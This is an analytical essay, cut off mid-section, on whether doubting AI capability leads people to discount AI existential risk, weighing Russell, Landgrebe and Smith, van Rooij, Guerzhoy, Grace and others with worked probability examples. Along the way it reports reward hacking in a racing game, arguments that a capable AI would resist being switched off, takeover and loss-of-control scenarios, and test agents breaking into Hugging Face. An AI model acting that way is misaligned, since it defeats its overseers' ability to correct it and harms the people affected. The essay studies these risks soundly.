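# Whether underestimating AI progress leads people to underestimate AI risk

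## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought. Since the 1950s, some leading experts in the field have warned that such machines could surpass humans, and that the consequences could be very bad, including human extinction. Others think this danger is remote or imaginary. Many of those who worry believe that the others underestimate the risk because they underestimate AI, doubting that machines will ever match human intelligence.

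Suppose a man asks a chatbot the way to the railway station and gets directions down a street that does not exist. When his daughter later mentions a news story about AI and human extinction, he dismisses it because he thinks a machine that can't find the station is not going to take over the world. He is assuming that AI will stay roughly as bad as it was that day, and that AI that bad cannot do enormous harm. People who make the claim think his main mistake is the first assumption.

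A more careful version of the same reasoning appears in print in *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, an American policy institute. The commentary points to chatbots that make up answers (about 37% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-4.5), judges generally intelligent systems a remote prospect, and wants policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. Yet it also grants that building such systems would be "extremely risky" until researchers make progress on controlling what they aim at. Its low concern rests largely on a belief about capability, which makes it an unusually clear example of this reasoning.

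### Human-level AI, catastrophe and the case for danger

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people can. Superhuman AI is far more capable than people in all fields that matter for power over events, such as science, strategy and persuasion. Many writers call it superintelligence, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

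An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered plague that killed a hundred million people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. A criminal with a fairly limited AI system might cause a lesser catastrophe, so a person can doubt that human-level AI will ever exist and still expect AI to help kill a great many people. A probability of "AI catastrophe" therefore means little unless the person giving it specifies the outcome and the date.

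The basic argument for danger is that an AI system, without any malice, could have goals that differ from ours and be too capable for us to correct. Stuart Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that engineers give AI systems a fixed objective, but people cannot state what they want completely and correctly. When the system is weak, the damage stays small. Brookings gives the example of a program that developers rewarded for points in a racing game, which went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A system far more capable than its makers would pursue a faulty objective by every means available. Its makers could not count on correcting it, because a system that is off achieves nothing, and a capable enough one would act beforehand to stay on. In a New York Times op-ed, Russell (2019) imagines a climate-control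 system that is told to restore pre-industrial levels of carbon dioxide and decides to remove the people. Critics especially dispute the claim that we could not correct such a system. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, holds that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless engineers build one in. Russell answers that the drive follows from almost any goal, because a machine needs to keep running to reach it.

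### Four readings of the claim

A person's capability belief is what they think AI can do now, what they think it will be able to do, and by when. Their risk estimate is the probability they give to a specified catastrophe from AI by a specified date. People who claim that the two are connected can mean quite different things.

On the logical reading, a low capability belief implies a low risk estimate. Supporting this reading requires argument more than surveys. If only human-level AI could cause an existential catastrophe, then someone who gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2100 cannot consistently put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by that date above 5%. A convincing route to existential catastrophe through weaker AI would count against this reading, because the argument assumes there is none. The capability belief also sets only an upper limit on the risk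 estimate. An engineer who feels certain that human-level AI will arrive within ten years may still put the risk at one in a thousand, because she expects her colleagues to keep it under control. Her conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that somebody builds human-level AI, is low, and her capability belief does not determine it.

The causal reading is a psychological claim that doubt about AI capability leads people to give low estimates of AI risk. An argument can be valid even if nobody holds its conclusion because of it. The British mathematician Alan Turing suspected that distaste often comes first and leads to the doubt about capability. In a BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), he remarked that many people reject the idea of a thinking machine "simply because they do not like the idea". A general suspicion of dramatic predictions could also lower both beliefs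 without either causing the other. The best evidence would be an experiment in which researchers change the capability beliefs of a random half of the participants and then ask everyone about risk. Following the same people for years to see which belief changes first would also help. Asking people for their reasons is weaker evidence, since they may offer the reason that sounds best.

On the statistical reading, the claim is only that, across a population, people who expect AI to be less capable also tend to think it less risky. To test this, a researcher has to ask the same people about both. In MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, based his conclusion on a poll in which he asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. AI Impacts'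 *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, a response rate of 41%. Nobody expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25, and 25% answered "never". Three quarters of the respondents therefore expected it eventually. Russell, who was already one of the best-known people warning about it, answered "more than 25 years".

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. According to a summary by FHI, the Oxford institute where Dafoe was a research associate, they objected to the survey's design and to Etzioni's reading of it, and found his figures similar to those of an earlier survey that Bostrom had helped to run. Etzioni answered constructively and apologised. Russell was not the only exception. In the World Economic Forum's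 *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two writers urged more work on AI risk even though both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted an early start because they thought the safety research would take decades. A few such people cannot refute a claim about averages, but they show that someone can have a late timeline (an estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive) and still be seriously concerned about AI risk.

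The corrective reading, which matters most to anyone who hopes to persuade, is that raising a person's estimate of AI capability will raise their estimate of the risk. It can fail even where the causal reading holds, because people can keep a conclusion after giving up the belief that first led them to it. Someone who stops believing that "machines will never be that clever" can still dismiss the risk because "we can always switch them off". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts the objections to worrying about AI into 35 items, and on a rough count only seven depend on how capable AI will become, or how fast. The list doesn't show how many people hold each objection, so those seven may be the popular ones, but it does show that sceptics have many other objections available. Evidence for the corrective reading would come from experiments in which people learn about AI progress and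 then estimate the risk, and from the years since late 2022, when chatbots gave much of the public reason to revise its beliefs about AI capability all at once.

### What it means to underestimate

To underestimate something is to put it below its true value, so judging whether someone has underestimated AI capability requires knowing the true value. This usually becomes known. Forecasters predict scores on AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, for a given date, and the results can then be checked. Their predictions have often been too low. Later events could also confirm or refute the Brookings commentator's July 2025 claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of a human technician. In Etzioni's poll, the ten-year window closed in September 2026, and "more than 25 years" could be proved wrong at any time before 2041. One working machine would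 refute "never", but no number of years without one would prove it.

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 this way. The date is more than seventy years off, and if extinction happened, no one would be left to score the forecasters. Survival would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 10%, they give humanity a 99% and a 90% chance of surviving to 2100, so survival would favour the first forecast by only 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1. Capability forecasters can build up a record because they answer many questions, some of which come due within months, whereas extinction is a single question that can be tested only once.

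Studies can still show that one group's risk estimates are lower than another's, or that a person's estimates are inconsistent. For example, someone who gives human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and existential catastrophe by then a 20% chance if it does, is committed to a risk of at least 18% and can't consistently answer 1%. Studies can also show that an estimate relies on a belief about AI capabilities that has since turned out false. Even that would not show that the estimate is too low, because people sometimes reach a sound number by bad reasoning, and the man with the chatbot could still be right about extinction even if he is wrong about chatbots. Nobody can yet show that high estimates are too high, either.

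Some of the terms used in this debate obscure the difficulty of assessing AI risk. Yampolskiy writes of "AI risk denial", modeled on climate-change denial, and defines it as doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus. He wants others to call out denial wherever they find it, but he concedes that "skepticism" is the fairer word for doubts about future superintelligent systems, since they do not exist and nobody can test them for safety. This concession applies to doubts about any risk estimate that depends on superhuman AI.

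### From Turing to Russell's charge of denial

The idea that people are calm about AI because they expect little of it is about as old as the computer. Turing answered a "heads in the sand" objection to thinking machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), and he discussed the danger directly in a BBC talk a year later. If a machine could think, he said, "it might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" He said that pigs or rats might in theory supersede us too, but we have lived beside them for so long without their getting much cleverer that we no longer worry about it and feel it must be millions of years away. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and would come within the next thousand years if it came at all, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote". He also noticed that speakers on the subject usually offered a "grain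 of comfort" by naming some human trait that no machine could ever imitate. He declined to do so because he believed no such limits existed.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, supplied the mechanism that later writers took up. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and that the resulting "explosion" would end either in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) called the starting point an ultraintelligent machine. He defined it, in a passage that Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity*, as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He said the benefits depended on the machine being docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.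 But fear did not dominate the paper, which opens with the statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Few people have ever expected machines to become more capable than Good did, and that expectation made him both hopeful and alarmed.

In 2009, half a century after Good's first paper, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's professional society, reviewed fears about the long-term future. In the passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, the panel reported overall scepticism about both an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but did not derive either doubt from the other.

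Russell accused AI researchers of dismissing the risk by denying that superhuman AI was possible. His main example was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report by a group of researchers for the long-running AI100 project, which said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell wrote that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before said in public that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible, and that they were saying it while their field was breaking through one barrier after another. He compared them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected that tribalism led researchers to take talk of risk as an attack on AI and to defend AI by predicting its failure. "We cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity," he concluded.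 In the op-ed, he made the same charge by describing a bus driver who, with all of humanity aboard, heads for a cliff as fast as he can and tells his passengers, "trust me, we’ll run out of gas before we get there!"

Russell's evidence is weaker than his rhetoric suggests. The AI100 sentence is about robots like those in films and includes a "probably", so it is a stretch to read it as declaring human-level AI impossible. Russell offers only a suspicion about motive. Many of the other dismissals he collects in the same article do not depend on doubting AI progress, including the off-switch argument, LeCun's point about self-preservation, and the psychologist Steven Pinker's trust in the safety culture of advanced societies. The bus analogy also assumes that there is a cliff ahead, meaning that advanced AI would be dangerous. A sceptic who rejects that assumption needs no opinion about whether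 AI will get that far. Russell does establish that betting on AI's failure is a poor safety plan for anyone who accepts that its success would be dangerous. This criticism fits the Brookings commentator, who accepts that danger, much better than it fits LeCun.

Hanna (2024), in *The Myth of AI, Existential Threat, Why The Myth Persists*, still maintains that no digital system will ever equal human mental powers, "not even in principle". But the most outspoken people in the industry have moved far from the position Russell complained of in 2019. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he marvels that most extinction warnings now come from the heads of the top AI companies, who by his account put the chance at 10% to 50% if they succeed. In that small group, high capability beliefs do accompany high risk estimates, which fits the statistical reading. But executives raising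 enormous sums to build the technology also have a commercial reason to want everyone to believe it is powerful.

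## The argument that without human-level AI there is no catastrophe

The shortest route from doubt about AI to calm about extinction has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Only human-level AI could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Machines can never reach human level.
3. So AI will never cause an existential catastrophe.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion, so the argument can only be challenged by disputing a premise. The same is true of an alibi. If only someone in London could have stolen a painting, and the suspect was never in London, then she didn't steal it. Evidence that she was in London would defeat the alibi, but it wouldn't prove that she took the painting. Similarly, refuting a premise here would remove one reason for being sure that AI won't cause a catastrophe, but it wouldn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

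Landgrebe and Smith (2022) give the fullest defence of the second premise in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, arguing that AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible. Even if they are right about the mathematics, it would justify being "without fear" only if weaker AI is nothing to fear, which is the first premise.

### The argument in numbers

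Few people are completely certain of either premise, and probabilities show what happens when they are not. Let H mean that somebody builds human-level AI this century, and let C mean that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century. Then

P(C) = P(H) × P(C|H) + P(not H) × P(C|not H)

P(C|H) is the conditional risk. P(C|not H) is the probability of catastrophe if nobody builds human-level AI, and it includes the case where weaker AI destroys civilisation before anyone builds it. The first premise sets P(C|not H) to zero and the second sets P(H) to zero, so for someone who accepts both, the whole sum is zero.

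Nobody has measured either risk, but suppose for illustration that the chance of catastrophe is 10% with human-level AI and 0.5% without it.

| Chance of human-level AI this century | Risk from human-level AI | Risk from weaker AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | about 0.5% | about 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.5% | about 0.5% | about 1% |
| 80% | 8% | 0.1% | 8.1% |

On these figures, someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible should put the risk at about one-sixteenth of the level estimated by someone who gives it an 80% chance, so beliefs about capability can make a very large difference. But the risk never falls below 0.5%, because weaker systems could still cause harm. Below a 5% chance of human-level AI, weaker AI accounts for roughly half of the total risk or more, so the first premise matters most to the estimates of people who most doubt that human-level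 AI will arrive.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* is by Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title, called the book "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". The reader who reviewed it for Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* was looking for the best book-length argument against imminent, world-ending AI, and chose this one.

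Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, breaks Landgrebe and Smith's argument into steps. They start from the claim that the brain is a complex system in a technical sense, meaning that its behaviour depends on more of its history than the last step or two, and that averaging over time discards information that matters. They hold that no mathematical model can predict such a system, and that even an approximate model will fail because its errors grow exponentially. They also hold that engineering human-level intelligence requires emulating the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require such a model. If all of this is true, nobody can engineer human-level intelligence or superhuman AI.

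Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only that nobody can model the brain with the mathematics we have now. Landgrebe and Smith say their claim is much stronger, and compare it to the proof that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop running. But mathematicians derived that result from logic alone, and Landgrebe and Smith offer no such derivation. They rely instead on the lack of any known method and on the opinions of physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the obstacle would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. That may be a reasonable prediction about mathematicians, but it is not a proof. Rapaport points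 out that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, though their descendants invented it.

Rapaport also denies that anyone needs to emulate a brain. He uses "emulate" to mean reproducing a system's inner workings, and "simulate" to mean getting the same results by any method. An AI researcher needs only the results, and they only have to fall within the wide range of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers manage without it. People act on partial, simplified pictures of the world, and Rapaport suspects that any mind has to, because one that tried to take in everything would be overwhelmed.

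The objection about emulation is the strongest because it would hold even if somebody supplied the missing proof. Chess programs beat every human player without modelling what goes on in a player's head. If Landgrebe and Smith were right about the brain, nobody could copy a human mind into a computer, but engineers could still look for other designs. They also don't dispute narrow AI, which does one kind of task well and already exists.

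Part of their argument could also apply to AI takeover. An AI system trying to take control of a country would have to deal with markets, armies and crowds, which are also complex systems. If no machine could cope with them, no machine would be very dangerous. But people cannot model these systems precisely either, and twentieth-century dictators still ruled whole populations.

### The claim that nobody can learn a mind from data

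In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to provide the formal proof that Landgrebe and Smith lack. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a computer could in principle do it. But they deny that anyone could in practice find the right program through machine learning, the method behind today's leading systems, in which a program adjusts itself to fit a large number of examples.

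They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She has perfect examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. She has enough memory for a program of some maximum length. Her program A has to clear only a very low bar:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

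Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of behaviours a human might display in situation *s*, so |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The number *n* measures how complicated the situations are, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but not too quickly. The program must do slightly better than chance. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success must not be negligible.

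The "Ingenia theorem" states that even this task is intractable, meaning that the time and data it requires grow so fast with *n* that no computer could finish it for situations of realistic complexity. The proof works by contradiction, starting from a problem already known to be intractable. Someone supplies strings of zeros and ones, each with a label, and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label perfectly or no program of that length predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that could learn from any examples. She could run it on the labelled strings, test the resulting program on fresh strings, and repeat this enough times to be confident. If the best program beat chance, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second. She would have solved an intractable problem quickly, which is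 impossible, so she cannot have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI resembling a human mind is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. To solve the labelled-strings problem, a learning method must handle any collection of examples that a computer can generate quickly. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to handle human behaviour, which is one highly structured collection. A record of human chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known for decades, but leaves open whether some method can learn human behaviour. Guerzhoy adds that if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the contents of photographs", the same proof would show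 that no program can learn to recognise images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, although programs have done so since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary, since a person with pen and paper can carry out any procedure. Guerzhoy doubts this will work. People have small working memories and write down their intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps has an easier task. If someone hides the steps, the task can become impossible in an uninteresting way, as when a learner has to predict messages encrypted with a secret key. He claims only that nobody has shown that machines can't learn human behaviour. His reply appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the theorem.

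His objection looks decisive against the theorem as a proof about AI. Even if it failed, the theorem would show only that nobody can train a human-like program. Dr. Ingenia's program succeeds only when it does something a human might do, so the formula would count a brilliant move as a failure if no human player would consider it. The theorem would therefore not rule out an alien program that is better than people at designing weapons.

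In a later workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) raises a broader difficulty for anyone who thinks that physical processes alone produced the human mind. If producing a creature with human-level language were intractable, it would be very hard to explain how evolution produced us. Either we are an almost unimaginable fluke, or problems that seem intractable are easier than nearly all computer scientists believe. This is a good argument against the claim that human-level AI will never arrive, but a weaker one against the claim that it won't arrive in the next few decades, because evolution had a whole planet and billions of years to work with.

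### Gödel's theorem and the Chinese room

An older argument that still turns up in these debates starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so they must be doing something that no ordinary computer can do. Turing had already answered an early version of this argument in his 1950 paper by pointing out that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of similar limits. Rapaport remains unconvinced by any argument that part of human thinking is beyond computation. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that the mind may be carrying out some other kind of computation, so someone might still be able to build a machine that does the same.

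If Penrose were right, computers would be unable to recognize certain mathematical truths. Showing that biology, hacking or strategy also requires the missing insight would take a further argument. A machine that can't prove a particular statement about its own rules might still find a flaw in a bank's security.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules that tell him which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. Many philosophers reply that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole system understands Chinese. This dispute hardly matters to the risk of catastrophe, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers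 are as good as a native speaker's. If the room sent out correct instructions for making a nerve agent, they would work whether or not it understood them.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, and that this will show up as mistakes. If they are right, the system is limited in what it can do as well as in what it can understand, so their argument has more bearing on danger than one about understanding alone. Claims like theirs can be tested, but they are not proofs. Guerzhoy sorted the best-known sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they involve, and found that a surprising number amounted to the claim that machines could not learn some ability from a feasible amount of data. Even the arguments he could express mathematically were far from proved.

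### The impossibility claims and the AI of 2026

Researchers do not agree that any system has reached human level as of October 2026, so the strict claim that human-level AI is impossible has not been refuted. Some of its supporting claims now look weaker. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. In 2023, Rapaport replied that ChatGPT arguably did this, though he distinguishes processing language from understanding it.

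Van Rooij and colleagues went further and claimed that the AI systems people actually build fail to meet even Dr. Ingenia's low standard. This is hard to believe of chatbots, since their answers to questions are very often something a person might say, while a random string of letters almost never is. They say that if an AI seems very human-like to you, "you are not testing it critically enough". Careful tests do often expose strange errors that casual use misses. But if every success counts as a sign of poor testing, it is hard to say what a system would have to do to prove them wrong.

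Today's systems also write working software and solve difficult mathematics problems. Someone who accepts this can still say, perhaps correctly, that they lack a human-like mind, but the case for danger rests on what the systems can do. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, the demonstration will come before a formal proof that such a system is possible.

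### How much doubt a proof leaves

A reader who finds one of these arguments convincing may still wonder how confident to be. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the mathematics of this for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster, they point out, has really calculated it on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument:

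P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does, the overall chance of disaster is a little over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. When an expert claims that something is impossible, its probability is zero if the expert's argument is sound, so any remaining probability comes from the possibility of a mistake.

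The same formula applies to human-level AI. Someone who is 99% sure that a proof of impossibility is sound should give human-level AI a probability of at most 1%, because a flawed proof would not guarantee that anybody builds it. If they would have given it an 80% chance this century without the proof, they should now give it 0.8%. In the illustration above, even a 1% chance of human-level AI raises the total risk only from 0.5% to about 0.6%. A convincing proof would therefore justify a much lower risk estimate, but not zero.

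A proof would have to be very good to deserve 99% confidence. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted, and many flawed papers never are. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Mathematicians check proofs more carefully than that, but Ord and colleagues distinguish calculation errors from errors in the underlying theory and in the model that connects the theory to the world. With the Ingenia theorem, for example, a reader could check every line of the mathematics, find nothing wrong and still be misled, because the theorem treats human behaviour as if it could be any collection of examples at all.

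One objection to this reasoning is that, given the uncertainty, the true risk could just as well be lower than the expert calculated. Ord and colleagues agree that this holds in general, but when the estimate is almost zero, the true risk can't be much lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the example of the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on catastrophic risk. No human argument is nearly reliable enough to support a number that small.

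Several independent arguments against human-level AI would reduce the doubt about their shared conclusion, but adding more impossibility arguments with the same weakness does little. Penrose covers the possibility that thinking is not ordinary computation, and van Rooij and colleagues cover the possibility that it is, yet both could be right about human minds and wrong about whether a machine could be dangerous.

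The philosopher Huw Price thinks a leftover risk of around one in a thousand plainly deserves attention. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. As a crude guide, he suggests the accident rate in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and would tolerate no higher risk for a threat to the whole species. One in a thousand is ten thousand times higher. He also recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

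*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. They say that anyone who took it seriously would have to spend their whole life preparing for one unlikely outcome. Governments and researchers have limited time, and attention to rogue AI may distract them from harms that are already happening. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer to people in general, but it won't persuade someone who believes they have a proof that those experts are wrong. In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Richards and colleagues support some research on unlikely extinction events but object to making AI extinction a global priority, and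 someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could reasonably agree with them.

### Catastrophe from weaker AI

The first premise has had much less attention than the second, and it is easier to attack. A system might not count as human-level AI if it was hopeless at writing novels and teaching small children, but it would still be alarming if it could break into computer networks, manipulate people and plan campaigns better than any human. Russell's argument about faulty objectives requires a system too capable for us to correct, and a machine might become that capable without being good at everything.

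A person with bad intentions could also cause harm with a system that has no objectives of its own. An AI system needs knowledge of biology and laboratory work to help someone make a pathogen, and the ability to find weaknesses in software to help someone attack a power grid. AI developers now test new models for both abilities and publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, discusses biological and cyber attacks as risks from general-purpose AI. Yampolskiy considers deliberate misuse the strongest argument against sceptics, because nobody can rule out that someone will build a dangerous system on purpose. How much harm that person can do still depends on how capable the system is, so beliefs about AI capability matter to this argument too.

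AI can be dangerous without reaching human level. Richards and colleagues, who think extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, accept that AI could accidentally contribute to the deaths of millions. Their example is AI in an automated nuclear strike system, where they argue that a flawed, not very intelligent program is more likely to cause such an accident than a superintelligent one. They point out that the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* merely follows a fixed list of conditions for setting off the bombs.

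People could also lose control gradually. A bank might let software decide who gets a loan, an army might let software choose targets because its enemy already does, and a government might let software draft its laws. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it. After enough of them, people may no longer understand how their institutions work or be able to run them without the machines, even if no single system is as capable as a person.

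Sceptics can reply that nearly all of these harms fall short of an existential catastrophe, since killing everyone is far harder than killing most people. Richards and colleagues argue that an AI system would need humans until machines had taken over mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and everything that connects them. They expect this to take a long time and to give people many chances to intervene.

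Their reply is strong against scenarios of sudden extinction. It also suggests that much of the gradual route to catastrophe requires human-level AI, since machines that could run the entire economy without us would be close to doing nearly all cognitive work. The reply is weaker against a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which would also count as an existential catastrophe. A dictatorship could use AI to watch everyone and identify dissidents before they organised, without needing human-level AI. Facial recognition already does part of this. Making such a regime permanent and global would be harder, because dictators die and their rivals can use the same technology.

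So the claim that only human-level AI could cause an existential catastrophe is too strong, although human-level AI may well be a much more likely cause than weaker systems. The size of the remaining risk depends partly on why human-level AI never arrives. If researchers get most of the way and then stall, there will be many systems that are very good at chemistry, programming and persuasion, and P(C|not H) could be well above the 0.5% in the illustration. If machine learning turns out to be a dead end and most of its recent successes shallow, the probability could be far lower. Someone who finds today's AI unimpressive will tend to expect the dead end, and so will give lower estimates for both terms of the formula.

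## Impossible, distant or slow, and what each does to a risk estimate

Most of the researchers in Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence eventually, but the science site Inverse reported that many would have picked "several centuries from now" if the poll had offered it. Answers of "never", "in several centuries" and "in thirty years" have very different consequences for a risk estimate, though all three can sound like underestimating AI.

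People can also expect little of AI without having a view on how soon it will advance. Some underestimate today's systems, some think progress will stop near human level, and some think AI will be clever but never act on its own.

| Belief | Risk by a given date | Risk ever | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is impossible | Only the risk from weaker AI | Only the risk from weaker AI | No effect |
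| It is possible but distant | Lower, especially for early dates | Same, unless the extra time helps | Same, unless the extra time helps |
| Today's systems are weaker than they really are | Lower for the next few years | Almost no effect | No effect |
| Progress will stop near human level | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| AI will never act on its own | Lower, but misuse remains | Lower, but misuse remains | Lower, but misuse remains |

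Someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible can still give a high estimate of the risk it would pose if it were built. Someone who thinks it is distant still counts the risk, but expects most of it to come later.

### Misjudging today's systems

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, responds to two publications that predicted doom within about a decade. He argues that current models are narrow and that nobody has yet observed any of the events that would have to happen first, such as an intelligence explosion. Even if he is right about current models, that is weak evidence about 2100. But people also use their beliefs about current models to judge the pace of progress, so those beliefs can affect a forecast more than they seem to.

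Suppose we could measure how far AI has come towards human level. Assuming steady progress, someone who thinks it has covered a tenth of the distance in ten years will expect the rest to take another 90, while someone who thinks it has covered half will expect another ten. If the distance covered doubles every year instead, a system a tenth of the way there will arrive in a little over three years. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on regulating AI, suggests that much of the public is calm because people don't fully understand exponential growth. But nobody has a reliable scale for the distance to human level, so we can't use this arithmetic to tell who is right.

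### A ceiling at human level

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* accepts that Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, might hit diminishing returns and stop, but argues that there is no reason it should stop at human intelligence. Chess programs, for example, kept improving after they reached human level.

A ceiling would still make a large difference if it existed. The case for danger relies on a system too capable for its makers to correct, and people have a lot of practice correcting other people. But programs can be copied, and a million copies of a competent hacker, working day and night, could be very dangerous even if none was cleverer than the original. Someone who expects a ceiling should therefore lower their conditional risk by an amount that depends on how well they think humans would cope with numbers and speed. They have no reason to change their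 timeline, and could consistently expect human-level AI next year.

### Clever machines that do nothing unasked

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) makes the most careful case for expecting AI to stay passive ("x-risk" means existential risk). Katja Grace points out that people mean very different things when they say an AI system has goals. A thermostat has a goal in a weak sense. At the other extreme, she imagines a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading your house, paying for research, influencing your culture and building a mining empire. Only systems towards that extreme have a reason to take control of everything.

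Grace thinks that systems might be very useful without working out for themselves how to reach an objective. A robot could tidy a house by following an enormous list of rules about what to do with its hands in each position, without ever looking for a surprising new way to do it. Companies may prefer such systems, since employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. The main reason to expect the opposite, which Grace also gives, is that people will pay for a system that saves them the trouble of planning.

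She presents this as a gap in the argument for danger that someone might fill, and doesn't claim to have refuted the argument. Since she wrote, AI companies have put a lot of effort into agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This makes it hard to maintain that AI will never take harmful steps that nobody requested, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will develop the goal of controlling everything. Even if Grace's passive systems become the norm, a person can still give them a harmful goal, so the risk from misuse remains.

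### Two people who disagree only about the date

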